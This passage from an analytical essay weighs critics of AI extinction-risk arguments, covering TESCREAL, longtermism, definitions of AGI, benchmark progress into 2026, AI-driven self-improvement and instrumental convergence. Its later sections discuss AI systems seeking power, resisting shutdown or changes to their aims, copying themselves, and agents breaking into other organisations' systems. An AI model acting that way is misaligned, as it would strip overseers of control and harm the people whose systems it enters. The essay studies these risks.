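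Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, raises the most serious problem with the influence claim. Gebru and Torres put both Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen in the TESCREAL bundle. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely because he thinks anyone who builds AGI with present knowledge will wipe out humanity, while Andreessen wants to speed it up because he thinks anyone who delays AI is responsible for the deaths of people it could have saved. If the same ideology leads to both positions, it can't explain why companies chose to develop AI quickly.

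Brennan does think the TESCREAL label might help an outsider in Silicon Valley notice what people there agree about. Both men assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread to the stars. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would similarly notice how much they agreed about, such as voting and the right to criticise rulers. But Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding all of them, when effective altruists often worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

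Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, part of a series that Torres curated, answers that AI's boosters and doomers have "common origins". They may, but we can't predict from shared origins which side will win. A better reply is that fear of AGI has led people to build it. Musk called AGI the "biggest existential threat" in 2014 and helped to found OpenAI the following year. In 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause and founded xAI three months later. Bostrom argued that people should still build AGI if they could align it with human values. Someone who expects AGI to arrive anyway, and distrusts whoever is likely to build it, has a motive to build it first.

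This explains Musk fairly well, and perhaps the founders of Anthropic. It doesn't explain Yudkowsky, or the many signatories who had no AI company. Yet DAIR's page describes a $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, as a "TESCREAL donation". Because the label covers money for both building AGI and stopping it, a reader can infer very little from it about what a donor wants. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. That position is much closer to Yudkowsky's than Andreessen's is.

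### Who pays people to think about extinction

Daniel Drezner, who teaches a course on the end of the world at Tufts University's Fletcher School, has a simpler explanation for the influence of wealthy believers. Hardly any organisations exist mainly to prevent disasters. Voters reward politicians who respond well to a crisis, but seldom notice one that never happened. With so few interest groups in the field, anyone willing to spend money on it can greatly influence how people think about it. Drezner says these funders are, in practice, "really wealthy dudes who read a lot of bad science fiction".

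Drezner wrote in April 2024, the month Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute closed. The institute, which Bostrom led, had received £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2018. Drezner calls some of the resulting ideas absurd, and his explanation gives readers a reason to discount some of the literature. But he still wants foundations to pay other scholars to think about existential risk, because he expects that anyone interested in it will otherwise drift towards the billionaires and avoid contradicting them.

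*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from Kayser-Bril's organisation, AlgorithmWatch, describes how the money reaches government. Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 its fellowship programme placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues see this as a direct channel of influence, but they don't name a proposal that Heinrich changed because of the adviser.

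In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), also published in *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examine four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities build the community and produce its knowledge at the same time. A student might first read about loss of control on a forum, take career advice from people who accept the argument, win a prize for an essay developing it, and later give a probability of catastrophe in a survey. That answer is not independent of the forum, so it adds less to the survey than it seems to. But most research fields recruit and train people in a similar way, and this doesn't show that they are wrong.

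### Systems without a defined purpose

The engineering argument in Gebru and Torres's paper has attracted less attention than the part about eugenics, but it is more useful for judging AI risk. An engineer who tests a lift knows how much weight it should carry and between which floors, so she can overload it, cut the power and check that the brakes hold. AGI's builders want a system that can do any task in any situation, but they don't agree on what such a system would be. OpenAI's charter describes machines that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", while an early promoter of the term wanted a program with its own "worries" and "feelings". Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design appropriate tests for such a system because nobody has said what people should and should not use it for, and that it is therefore unsafe however well it performs in a demonstration.

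Their argument applies to existing systems. Meta advertised its language model Galactica as able to summarise academic papers and solve mathematical problems, among other tasks. It withdrew the public demonstration after three days, once users had generated authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from eating crushed glass to antisemitism. Gebru and Torres would prefer developers to build well-defined tools, such as translation software for particular languages. They report that a start-up translating Ethiopian languages lost potential investors who believed that OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, even though the large models perform poorly in those languages.

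"Cannot be tested" is a little too strong. Manufacturers test personal computers for fire and electric shock, even though a personal computer has no single purpose either. Evaluators can likewise check whether a general AI system will help somebody make a virus or will copy itself to another server. Such tests can find dangers but can't rule out others. Testing is harder when a system chooses its own steps, which a personal computer doesn't do.

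Some people who worry about advanced AI agree. *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, a post by a full-time AGI safety researcher, says that in one sense the methods used for very dependable machines obviously don't apply to AGI. If an owner told an AGI to found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did, no engineer could list in advance everything the system might have to do. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio, writing in *Science*, urge governments to prepare for AI systems "that cannot be safely tested". Bengio signed the extinction statement, so one of its best-known signatories nearly agrees with two of its severest critics on this point.

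Gebru and Torres's practical conclusion does not depend on the history of eugenics. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reaches the same conclusion on scientific grounds, arguing that researchers should replace AGI with specific engineering and social goals.

The testing argument is compatible with all four premises of the loss-of-control argument. A system that nobody can test properly might still be very capable, pursue unintended aims and resist correction. The testing argument also partly supports the fourth premise, that people would fail to stop such systems in time, because operators who can't learn from tests how a system will behave may find out only after releasing it. They might still notice the problem and switch the system off.

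Grba's overview is similarly mixed. He finds it plausible that engineers might irreversibly entrust critical tasks to powerful systems that nobody can adequately control, which also supports the fourth premise. But he disputes the third, because he sees no reason why software built to pursue a fixed goal would develop the concept of domination by itself and adopt it as its "ultimate purpose". Defenders of the premise argue that power is useful for almost any purpose, as with the revenue-maximising system that keeps spare copies of itself, not that software would make domination its ultimate purpose. Much of the rest of the overview concerns culture, including the "turgid" and "kitschy" prose of famous science fiction writers, and has no bearing on what machines will do.

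### The moral claim

Longtermism has a mild form and a strong one. Most people who want to limit climate change already accept the mild form, because much of the benefit will go to people who aren't born yet. In 2019 the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defended a strong form, which holds that someone comparing actions can often ignore their effects over the next hundred or even thousand years and consider only later ones.

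The argument for the strong form relies on very large numbers. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could support 10<sup>58</sup> digital people (conscious minds running on computers). On that estimate, reducing the probability of extinction by one part in 10<sup>40</sup> would save 10<sup>18</sup> lives on average, or 125 million times the number of people alive today. A calculation like this can make almost any harm to living people look small, and Torres asks what would be "off the table" for someone who accepted it.

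Brennan replies that longtermists rarely behave this way. Philosophers in the movement treat these tiny-probability arguments as paradoxes and look for the flaw in them. The movement's large funders divide their money between present and future people. Brennan argues that Torres has mostly found longtermists raising funds, advising governments and talking to journalists, as every social movement does. This is a fair answer to the charge that longtermists do terrible things, but a weaker defence of the theory, because on Brennan's own account believers stay sensible by getting off "the crazy train", which means they stop following the theory's implications at a point they can't justify.

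Loi and colleagues concentrate on the theory. They accept that future people matter and say AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to calculations in which even a 1 per cent chance of extinction, multiplied by a practically infinite number of future lives, outweighs every concern about people alive now. Such calculations leave out rights and dignity because nobody can express them as a number of lives. They add that risks with long causal chains get too little attention. For instance, violations of human rights might weaken democracy until states could no longer cooperate against an existential threat. They call this path about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI, though they offer no evidence for the comparison and say the argument needs more research.

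They also argue that expected-value calculations ideally need objective probabilities, like the frequency of heads in many coin tosses, and that surveys of AI experts provide only personal judgements. Decision theory permits the use of personal probabilities, and decision theorists have worked with them since the 1950s. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody has good grounds for these particular judgements is harder to answer.

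### Counting only people who are alive

If concern about AI depended on longtermism, it should disappear once future people no longer count. A short calculation shows that it does not. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, and about 8 billion people are alive:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

A 1 per cent risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion, without counting any future people. The 1 per cent is only an illustration. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, which gives about 30 million deaths if the population stays the same. The median AI expert's 3 per cent gives 240 million, and a risk of one in a million gives 8,000. Someone who thinks the probability is close to zero can reject the worry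 for that reason, but they would be disputing the facts about AI, not the moral weight of the future.

The calculation treats a small chance of killing everyone as equivalent to the certain death of a smaller number. Some people reject that and might prefer to think in terms of rights, as AlgorithmWatch does. But on most accounts of rights, it would also be very wrong for a company to expose 8 billion people to a 1 per cent chance of death without asking them.

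Brennan notes that the people most worried about AI usually expect the danger within decades. Globaia presents a remark by Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as an example of TESCREAL thinking. Asked about present harms such as biometric surveillance, he replied that extinction was not "very distant" and that other issues would cease to matter once everyone was dead. The remark is a poor example of longtermism because Tegmark was arguing that living people might die soon, though a listener may well find it dismissive.

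### How the risk ranks against other causes

Longtermism matters much more when someone with limited money has to rank the risk against other causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foundation has $1 billion. It could spend the money on malaria prevention and save 200,000 lives at $5,000 each, or on AI safety research that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. The table compares the two options, depending on whose lives the foundation counts.

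| Whom the foundation counts | Expected lives saved by the AI research | Lives saved by malaria prevention | Reduction in extinction risk at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 billion people alive now | 80,000 | 200,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Those people and a trillion future ones | About 10 million | 200,000 | About 1 in 5 million |
| Those people and Bostrom's 10<sup>58</sup> | About 10<sup>53</sup> | 200,000 | About 1 in 5 × 10<sup>52</sup> |

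A foundation that counts only living people should choose malaria prevention. If it also counts a trillion future people, the AI research becomes about fifty times better, although nothing about the technology has changed. In the last row, the foundation should choose the research even if it has almost no chance of working. AlgorithmWatch fears this result, which leaves the foundation with no reason to check whether the research is any good.

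Brennan says that "philosophy doesn't really enter into" the disagreement between Torres and longtermists. That is roughly right when comparing two extinction threats, but wrong when comparing AI with malaria. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes extinction at one in a thousand, so counting future people makes climate change more urgent as well, and whether AI comes first depends on which danger is more likely. Malaria kills many people without threatening the species, so whether one counts future people can by itself decide how it ranks against AI.

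Longtermism also determines what counts as a catastrophe. As Grba points out, Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk includes a failure to reach "technological maturity". By that definition, a society that lived sustainably and fairly for a million years, but never advanced much beyond present technology, would have suffered an existential catastrophe, as would one that died in a nuclear war. Many people would be happy to live in the first society, and they can reject Bostrom's definition while still wanting to prevent AI systems from killing them.

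## Critics who deny that general machine intelligence is coming

Some critics deny the first premise of the loss-of-control argument, that developers will build very capable general systems. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises, so if this one's probability is close to zero, the whole scenario's is too. If these critics are right, readers should lower their estimate of the risk, which they couldn't justify doing from an account of someone's motives alone.

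### Mueller and unlimited generality

Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor of public policy who has studied information technology policy for four decades, calls AGI an "illusion" that distorts and distracts digital governance in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025, *Journal of Cyber Policy*). He attributes the fear of AGI to three fallacies: that a machine's intelligence can be unlimited in generality, that machines will have human-like goals and a wish to survive, and that superior calculating power would make them all-powerful. The Internet Governance Project (2024) was promoting a version of his argument with the same three fallacies in May 2024, so the argument predates most of the systems that people now cite against it.

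The fallacy of unlimited generality concerns the first premise. Mueller thinks the idea of a machine with a generalised intelligence like a person's is flawed from the start, and that nobody has a measurable definition of it. An engineer can check whether a program plays chess or translates Amharic, but it is much less clear how to check for general intelligence, or whether there is any such thing.

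Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, is blunter. He called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, The Decoder reports, arguing that the phrase really means human-level intelligence and that human intelligence only appears general. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered that LeCun was simply wrong. According to The Decoder, Hassabis thinks this kind of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which could do every possible task. People can't do that, but the same brain can learn to lay bricks, read music and argue a case in court, and Hassabis considers that "extremely general".

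Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that a single computing machine can carry out any computation that any other such machine can. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher discussing AGI under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that this universal machine generally works much more slowly than the machine it imitates, and that an intelligent response may also have to be quick. Slowness can therefore make a machine useless in practice even if it has no limits in principle, and a machine with such limits can still outperform people at most jobs.

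The first premise doesn't require a universal intelligence. The philosopher Leonard Dung writes that a dangerous system would presumably need to surpass humans in some strategically important areas, such as planning, persuasion and hacking, and be notably competent in many others. Such a system might be unable to fold laundry or write a good poem. Mueller's objection is a good one against a machine that can do anything, but it doesn't show that developers can't build the machine Dung describes.

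LeCun and his colleagues want to replace the concept of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". He evidently believes both that no intelligence is truly general and that machines could surpass people.

### Many definitions and no agreement

Mueller's point about definitions is stronger, although the problem now is that AGI has too many of them. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart classify them in *Unsocial Intelligence* and find that they rest on incompatible values and assumptions. Salvaggio (2025) gives examples in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*. Dario Amodei's standard is a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft requires only one that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. Salvaggio also describes a conversation in which the journalist Ezra Klein and a former White House adviser redefined AGI several times.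 They ended with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, and Salvaggio notes that this definition could also describe a calculator.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gives a definition that researchers can test systems against. It counts a system as AGI if its mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Systems are scored on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent, using adapted versions of the tests that psychologists give to people. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of research on human cognitive tests.

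By this definition, AGI had not arrived in 2025. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the results as "jagged", because the systems did very well on knowledge and badly on some basic abilities, especially storing long-term memories. It also points out that AI researchers, not the psychologists who built the theory, chose how to adapt the tests to machines and how to weight the results. The researchers should disclose those choices.

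Weighting the abilities equally is a reasonable way to describe an educated adult, but it doesn't show which gaps would keep a machine under control. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on long-term memory would fail the test despite scoring 90 per cent. Its poor memory might make it harmless, because it would lose track of any plan that took weeks, or its operators might make up for the gap by giving it a notebook.

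Other researchers think the same generation of technology is already AGI. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and should judge machines the same way. They admit that there is no sharp threshold. Johnson describes their three tiers of evidence: conversation good enough to pass a Turing test, expert work such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think that the leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third is more than we ask of most people.

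Hassabis had said about two weeks earlier that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026). Later that year, he said at Google's developer conference that AGI was possible within five years, The Decoder reports. All of these people could have watched the same systems and still disagreed, because they were applying different standards. A list of what systems can and can't do will help a reader assess the first premise more than the question of whether AGI has arrived.

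### Would it have to be intelligent?

Philosophers attacked the *Nature* commentary on other grounds. Tim Maudlin asked readers of Daily Nous to imagine an enormous look-up table that pairs every message anyone might type with a suitable reply. The table would pass any test conducted through a keyboard, but Maudlin says nobody would call it intelligent, because the intelligence belongs to the people who wrote it. He thinks that how a system produces its answers matters, and that it is reasonable to demand more evidence from a machine than from a person whose brain we know to be like our own.

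Salvaggio (2026) objects in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that the commentary relies on functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. In his earlier article, he compared language models to bridges, which solve an engineering problem when they hold up under traffic without anyone concluding that they understand gravity.

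Maudlin and Salvaggio may both be right about minds, but a system could still be effective without one. If someone could build Maudlin's table, it could negotiate a contract or talk a bank clerk into revealing a password, and knowing that it wasn't intelligent wouldn't help the clerk. This objection, like Westerstrand and colleagues' point that language models understand nothing, counts against the first premise only if the critic can name something that an unintelligent system couldn't do.

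### Jon Lindsay's two arguments

Jon Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, is one of the few critics of AGI who work in security studies. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he makes two arguments that a reader should judge separately. He explains why people talk about AGI, and he claims that machines lack something essential.

Lindsay thinks talk of AGI is largely "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech meant to persuade by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. He points to the money involved, with Morgan Stanley expecting investment in American data centres to reach $3 trillion by 2029. AI companies can use safety rules against smaller rivals, and defence contractors and the officials who buy weapons benefit when people fear that China or Russia will win the race to superintelligence. Lindsay calls this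 "securitization" and compares it to exaggerated warnings of catastrophic cyberwar, when most hostile activity online is ordinary espionage.

Lindsay uses "securitization" differently from Buzan and Wæver, who leave open whether a danger is real. He uses it to mean the incentive to exaggerate a danger, so a reader who accepts his label has already accepted that the danger is smaller than people say.

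His account of the incentives is plausible, though the companies' lobbying record is more mixed than he suggests. But Frankfurt's bullshitter is like the invented company that issues warnings regardless of the facts. Such warnings give readers no reason to raise or lower their estimate of the risk.

Lindsay also accuses people who predict AGI of contradicting themselves. His example is the last book by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, written with Eric Schmidt and others, which predicts that AI will both determine the world's order and destabilise it. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, and Lindsay thinks this is why stories about AGI can include both paradise and doom. The book's predictions are vague, but they don't strictly contradict each other. Nuclear weapons helped to organise the Cold War order and also threatened to destroy it. Even if the book were inconsistent,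 that would not affect other people's arguments for expecting capable machines.

Lindsay's other argument denies the first premise. He puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". In support, he quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". Lindsay thinks this is still true of language models because they can't commit themselves to anything in a shared social world.

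Lindsay applies the idea to the military decision cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors can observe and automated weapons can act. AI can make predictions, by which he means using statistics to fill in missing data. But people have to supply the judgement that guides the whole cycle, including its goals and values. A program might estimate that an attack on a bridge has a 70 per cent chance of success and would kill 40 civilians, but it can't decide whether the bridge is worth 40 lives, because it has no values of its own.

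The bridge example shows only that values have to come from outside the calculation, which is a narrower conclusion than Lindsay's. Once a commander has supplied them, a machine might do the rest of the planning better than the commander's staff. A chess program doesn't care about winning, yet it chooses better moves than people who care a great deal. To show that machines will remain limited, Lindsay would have to identify tasks that nobody can do well without caring about the result, and explain why a system with goals supplied by others would fail at them. He fairly acknowledges that a short essay can't do justice to such long-debated philosophical questions, but this leaves "approximately zero" without much support.

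Lindsay's estimate also depends partly on his definition of AGI as a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in every area. A machine that surpassed people at everything except poetry would not count, and he accepts that AI will outperform people at many specific tasks. His estimate could therefore be right even if developers build the kind of system that the first premise describes.

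Much of the essay doesn't depend on either argument, because the dangers it describes could be serious whether or not AGI is possible. Lindsay worries that armies will trust automation too much, stumble into long wars that AI fails to win, and neglect the training of officers. He also fears a financial crisis if investors lose faith in AI.

### What 81 journal articles can show

Bareis and colleagues, who study science, technology and society rather than security, reviewed the academic literature to see whether it gives good reasons for its predictions. Their review is the most systematic evidence on this side of the debate. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for articles that linked AI with phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue" or uncontrollable AI.

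| Stage | Articles left |
|---|---|
| Records from both databases | 233 |
| After removing 45 duplicates | 188 |
| After reading the abstracts | 110 |
| After reading the articles in full | 81 |

At least two of the three researchers read each article in the final sample. They used a shared coding sheet with questions about how the article defined AI, how it estimated dates and probabilities, and what it said about the economic and political conditions that AI depends on.

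Bareis and colleagues found that the articles often described machines as if they were human. Many presented AI as humanity's competitor and measured its progress by its victories in chess, Go or *Jeopardy!*. Others defined dangerous AI by its inner life. One predicted that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality, and another divided history into the periods before and after machines acquire self-consciousness. The articles seldom explained how software would acquire motives or self-consciousness.

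Probability estimates were common too. One author estimated a 5 per cent probability of AGI within a few years, and a pair of philosophers suggested that language agents could reduce the likelihood of an AI catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues think such figures look more precise than the evidence justifies, and make their authors look like "experts" who can calculate the future.

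They were most struck that almost none of the articles discussed the chips, data centres, investment and politics that any AI system depends on. In the others, AI kept improving as if by itself. One exception was David Thorstad, who argued that the intelligence explosion hypothesis assumes a rate of growth that recent evidence doesn't support. Chipmakers find it ever harder to shrink transistors, researchers' productivity is falling, and any route to better AI will eventually meet physical limits.

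These criticisms are useful, and an author who predicts that humans will lose control by 2100 should explain where the electricity will come from. But Bareis and colleagues mostly report their findings as "many" articles or "a considerable proportion", so a reader can't tell whether 20 or 60 of the 81 articles relied on machine consciousness. They have published the full list, so someone else could count them.

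These critics also object to nearly every way of defining capable AI. They call definitions based on consciousness speculative, and they say that definitions based on what a system can do treat people as machines. But behavioural definitions, like the one in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, avoid that speculation.

The choice of databases causes a bigger problem, because many of the important arguments in this field appear elsewhere. Bareis and colleagues reasoned that journals with strict standards would contain the best arguments. But Carlsmith wrote his report for a grant-maker, Bostrom set out his case in a book, and AI companies and testing organisations publish their experiments on their own websites. Much of the technical research appears in preprints. A search for original articles in the two databases would find none of these unless a journal had published a version. It would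 also miss an article about "misalignment" or "loss of control" that used none of the chosen search terms.

Bareis and colleagues list their reliance on the two databases as a limitation. They cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and other publications without peer review dominate the debate, and they think the databases exclude critics as well, since critical voices seem to publish elsewhere. They nevertheless conclude that policymakers can regard these futures as "wishful worries" rather than plausible trajectories. The sample can't support this conclusion. It shows that the arguments in a set of indexed articles were often weak, which doesn't make the futures implausible, just as finding 81 weak articles about climate change would not refute climate science.

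The review came out in January 2026, but its search dates from September 2024, so it doesn't cover systems released in between. Academic articles also often take a year or more to appear, so many of those in the search must discuss systems from 2023 or earlier.

### Has self-improvement appeared?

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) examines the evidence for I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines keep designing better machines. Mohamed El Louadi teaches at the University of Tunis's Higher Institute of Management, and his paper was a preprint under review as of 30 November 2025. He finds no case of sustained, autonomous self-improvement in the sixty years since Good wrote. He concludes that the idea of existential risk works "less as science than as ideology" and distracts from the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

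He offers several kinds of evidence:

- Human researchers, not AI systems, came up with every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025.
- Experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off.
- Better performance followed smoothly from more computing power and data, with no sudden jump.
- Spending on research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on a multiple-choice test called MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

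His point about human researchers was strong when he made it, but his other points have problems. A system that already answers 90 per cent of MMLU questions correctly can't gain another 16.1 points. Smaller gains near the top of a test don't show that progress is slowing.

His graph of smooth progress has a subtler fault. He explains that he calculated the line for "observed" progress from the growth in computing power, using a known formula for how much performance should improve, rather than plotting test results. The line will be smooth as long as computing power grows smoothly, and it would look the same if AI systems had secretly been doing half the research.

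El Louadi also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. It should, but only slightly, because Good's process can't start until machines can do AI research, and for most of those years they could barely hold a conversation. Suppose a reader thought in advance that an explosion this century had a 10 per cent chance, and that even if one was coming, there was a 90 per cent chance of seeing no sign of it by 2025. Seeing no sign lowers the reader's estimate from 10 per cent to about 9. Someone who had predicted an explosion by 2025 should change their mind much more.

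The first premise doesn't require an intelligence explosion, because human engineers could build very capable general systems through steady work. Thorstad's argument is also limited because he was criticising the idea that machines will come to exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. A system only somewhat better than people at hacking and planning could still be hard to control.

### The record to late 2026

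Progress on several difficult tests has been very fast since El Louadi wrote. In the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the hardest of which are in Tier 4. METR estimates the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The table shows these results alongside figures that Anthropic published in June and September 2026 about its own research.

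| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| Best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Length of task in METR's tests | About 3.5 hours (system released August 2025) | At least 16 hours (system tested March 2026) |
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, in per cent (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
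| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

Each of these figures should be read with some caution. On ARC-AGI-3, the same OpenAI system scored 99.9 per cent with software that included OpenAI's own memory-management features, so the result depends heavily on the set-up. Epoch corrected many faulty FrontierMath problems between the two dates, so the scores come from slightly different sets of problems. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Anthropic's figures come from a company that was about to sell shares, and it used its own models to rate how much of the research they led.

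Bareis and colleagues' warning about benchmarks applies here too. A high score on puzzles and mathematics doesn't prove competence at everything else, since these tests, unlike most work, have clear right answers. Even so, the results are very hard to reconcile with El Louadi's description of current systems as "narrow" or with his claim of diminishing returns. His claim that the pace hasn't changed also looks doubtful, because Epoch found that the best score on its combined index of many tests rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The pace has been roughly steady since then, so this looks like a single acceleration rather than the start of a runaway process.

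The evidence on self-improvement is more favourable to El Louadi. Although Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, the company has found no sustained doubling of its research speed. Both can be true because coding is only part of research. Suppose a team spends 40 of every 100 hours writing code and the other 60 choosing experiments, waiting for computers and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding five times as fast, those 40 hours shrink to 8 and the whole job takes 68 hours, which makes the team about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other 60 hours would remain and the team still couldn't double its speed.

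METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier doesn't directly contradict this, because the models' rate of improvement also depends on computing power, whereas research speed is how quickly people and machines do the work. But METR credited AI with much of the increase, so AI is speeding up AI research at least somewhat.

Cunningham and colleagues judge that these feedback loops are not yet strong enough to set off an intelligence explosion. As an invented example, suppose AI makes research 10 per cent faster, the resulting models add another 5 per cent, the next ones 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains shrink, and their total never exceeds 20 per cent. But if the first 10 per cent led to another 12, and that to another 14.4, each gain would be larger than the last, and progress would keep accelerating until it reached some other limit, such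 as a shortage of chips. A modest change in how much each improvement contributes to the next can turn the first outcome into the second, so the loops' weakness today is not a reliable guide to their strength in a few years.

El Louadi's central claim therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that nobody has shown sustained self-improvement without people in charge. But he treated self-improvement as entirely unobserved, and AI systems now do a substantial part of the work of building their successors. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", a stronger claim than his own company's measurements support.

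### Objections that test scores can't answer

Surveys of experts also go out of date quickly. Salvaggio's article of March 2025 relies on a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They were judging only that method and had not seen the systems of 2026. Some would probably answer differently now. Others, like LeCun, still think language models are the wrong path to AGI, and a high score on a mathematics test can't prove them wrong.

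The physical limits Thorstad describes also still apply, because every system needs chips and electricity. The recent results suggest only that these limits lie above the level systems have reached, so a critic who relies on these limits has to estimate how far above that level they are.

Even a perfect score on every test in the table would not refute Mueller's claim that unlimited generality makes no sense, or Maudlin's view that correct answers don't amount to intelligence. For the same reason, neither claim predicts what machines will fail to do. AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, whether or not they counted as intelligent.

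Lindsay's distinction between prediction and judgement is more useful because researchers can test it. If he is right, AI systems should do well on problems that somebody else has set and badly at deciding what is worth doing. A little evidence supports this. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. OpenAI likewise said in September that its automated "research intern" handles well-defined tasks while people still set the priorities.

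Two case studies are little evidence, and nobody knows whether the weakness will last. If it lasts, it would also slow the feedback loop, since people would have to keep choosing which experiments to run. But Lindsay's argument implies that the weakness is permanent, because computers will never care about anything. If later systems choose research questions that experts consider worth asking, then either those systems have begun to care or good judgement doesn't require caring.

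## Critics who deny that AI systems would seek power or escape control

A reader can expect AI systems to become very capable and still think that people will keep control of them. The systems might have only the aims their developers intended, have no reason to seek power, or be unable to get far before people stopped them. Each possibility contradicts one of the other three premises of the loss-of-control argument. Critics developed most of their objections before AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, so those events can be used to test the objections.

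### How different aims could lead to the same behaviour

Most arguments for the third premise rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that a few intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, are useful for almost any final goal. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the idea in papers published in 2008 and 2012. An AI system that fetches coffee, one that makes paperclips and one that protects whales would all be unable to do their jobs if switched off, and all three could do more with extra money and computing power. Each also has a reason to stop people from changing its aim, because a paperclip-maker given a different aim will make fewer paperclips. If this is right, we can predict some of a system's behaviour without knowing its aim.

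The second fallacy Mueller identified is the belief that machines will have human-like goals and a wish to survive, which the Internet Governance Project classes as anthropomorphism. This is a fair objection to anyone who assumes that an intelligent machine would be ambitious or afraid of death, as some of the articles that Bareis and colleagues reviewed do. But the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on either assumption. A chess program has no wish to live, but it defends its king because it would otherwise lose the game. To answer this argument, a critic has to show that future systems won't pursue goals in this way, or that gaining power wouldn't serve the goals they have.

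### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad grants that power is useful and asks how much follows from that. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that other writers tend to run together:

- Goal Realization: power would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
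- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control permanently.

Thorstad argues that agents don't always pursue what would help them achieve their goals. Money would help him with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Agents that do pursue something useful won't necessarily pursue it to a catastrophic degree, just as most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world. Thorstad thinks the case for existential risk needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that AI systems would pursue useful things to that degree, and that the leading defences of the case establish something weaker.

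One defence starts from misalignment, where a system's goals differ from what people want. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but points out that even caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea would make a system misaligned. A catastrophe would require a system that gave far too little weight to human disempowerment, or valued some other goal so highly that it outweighed everything else.

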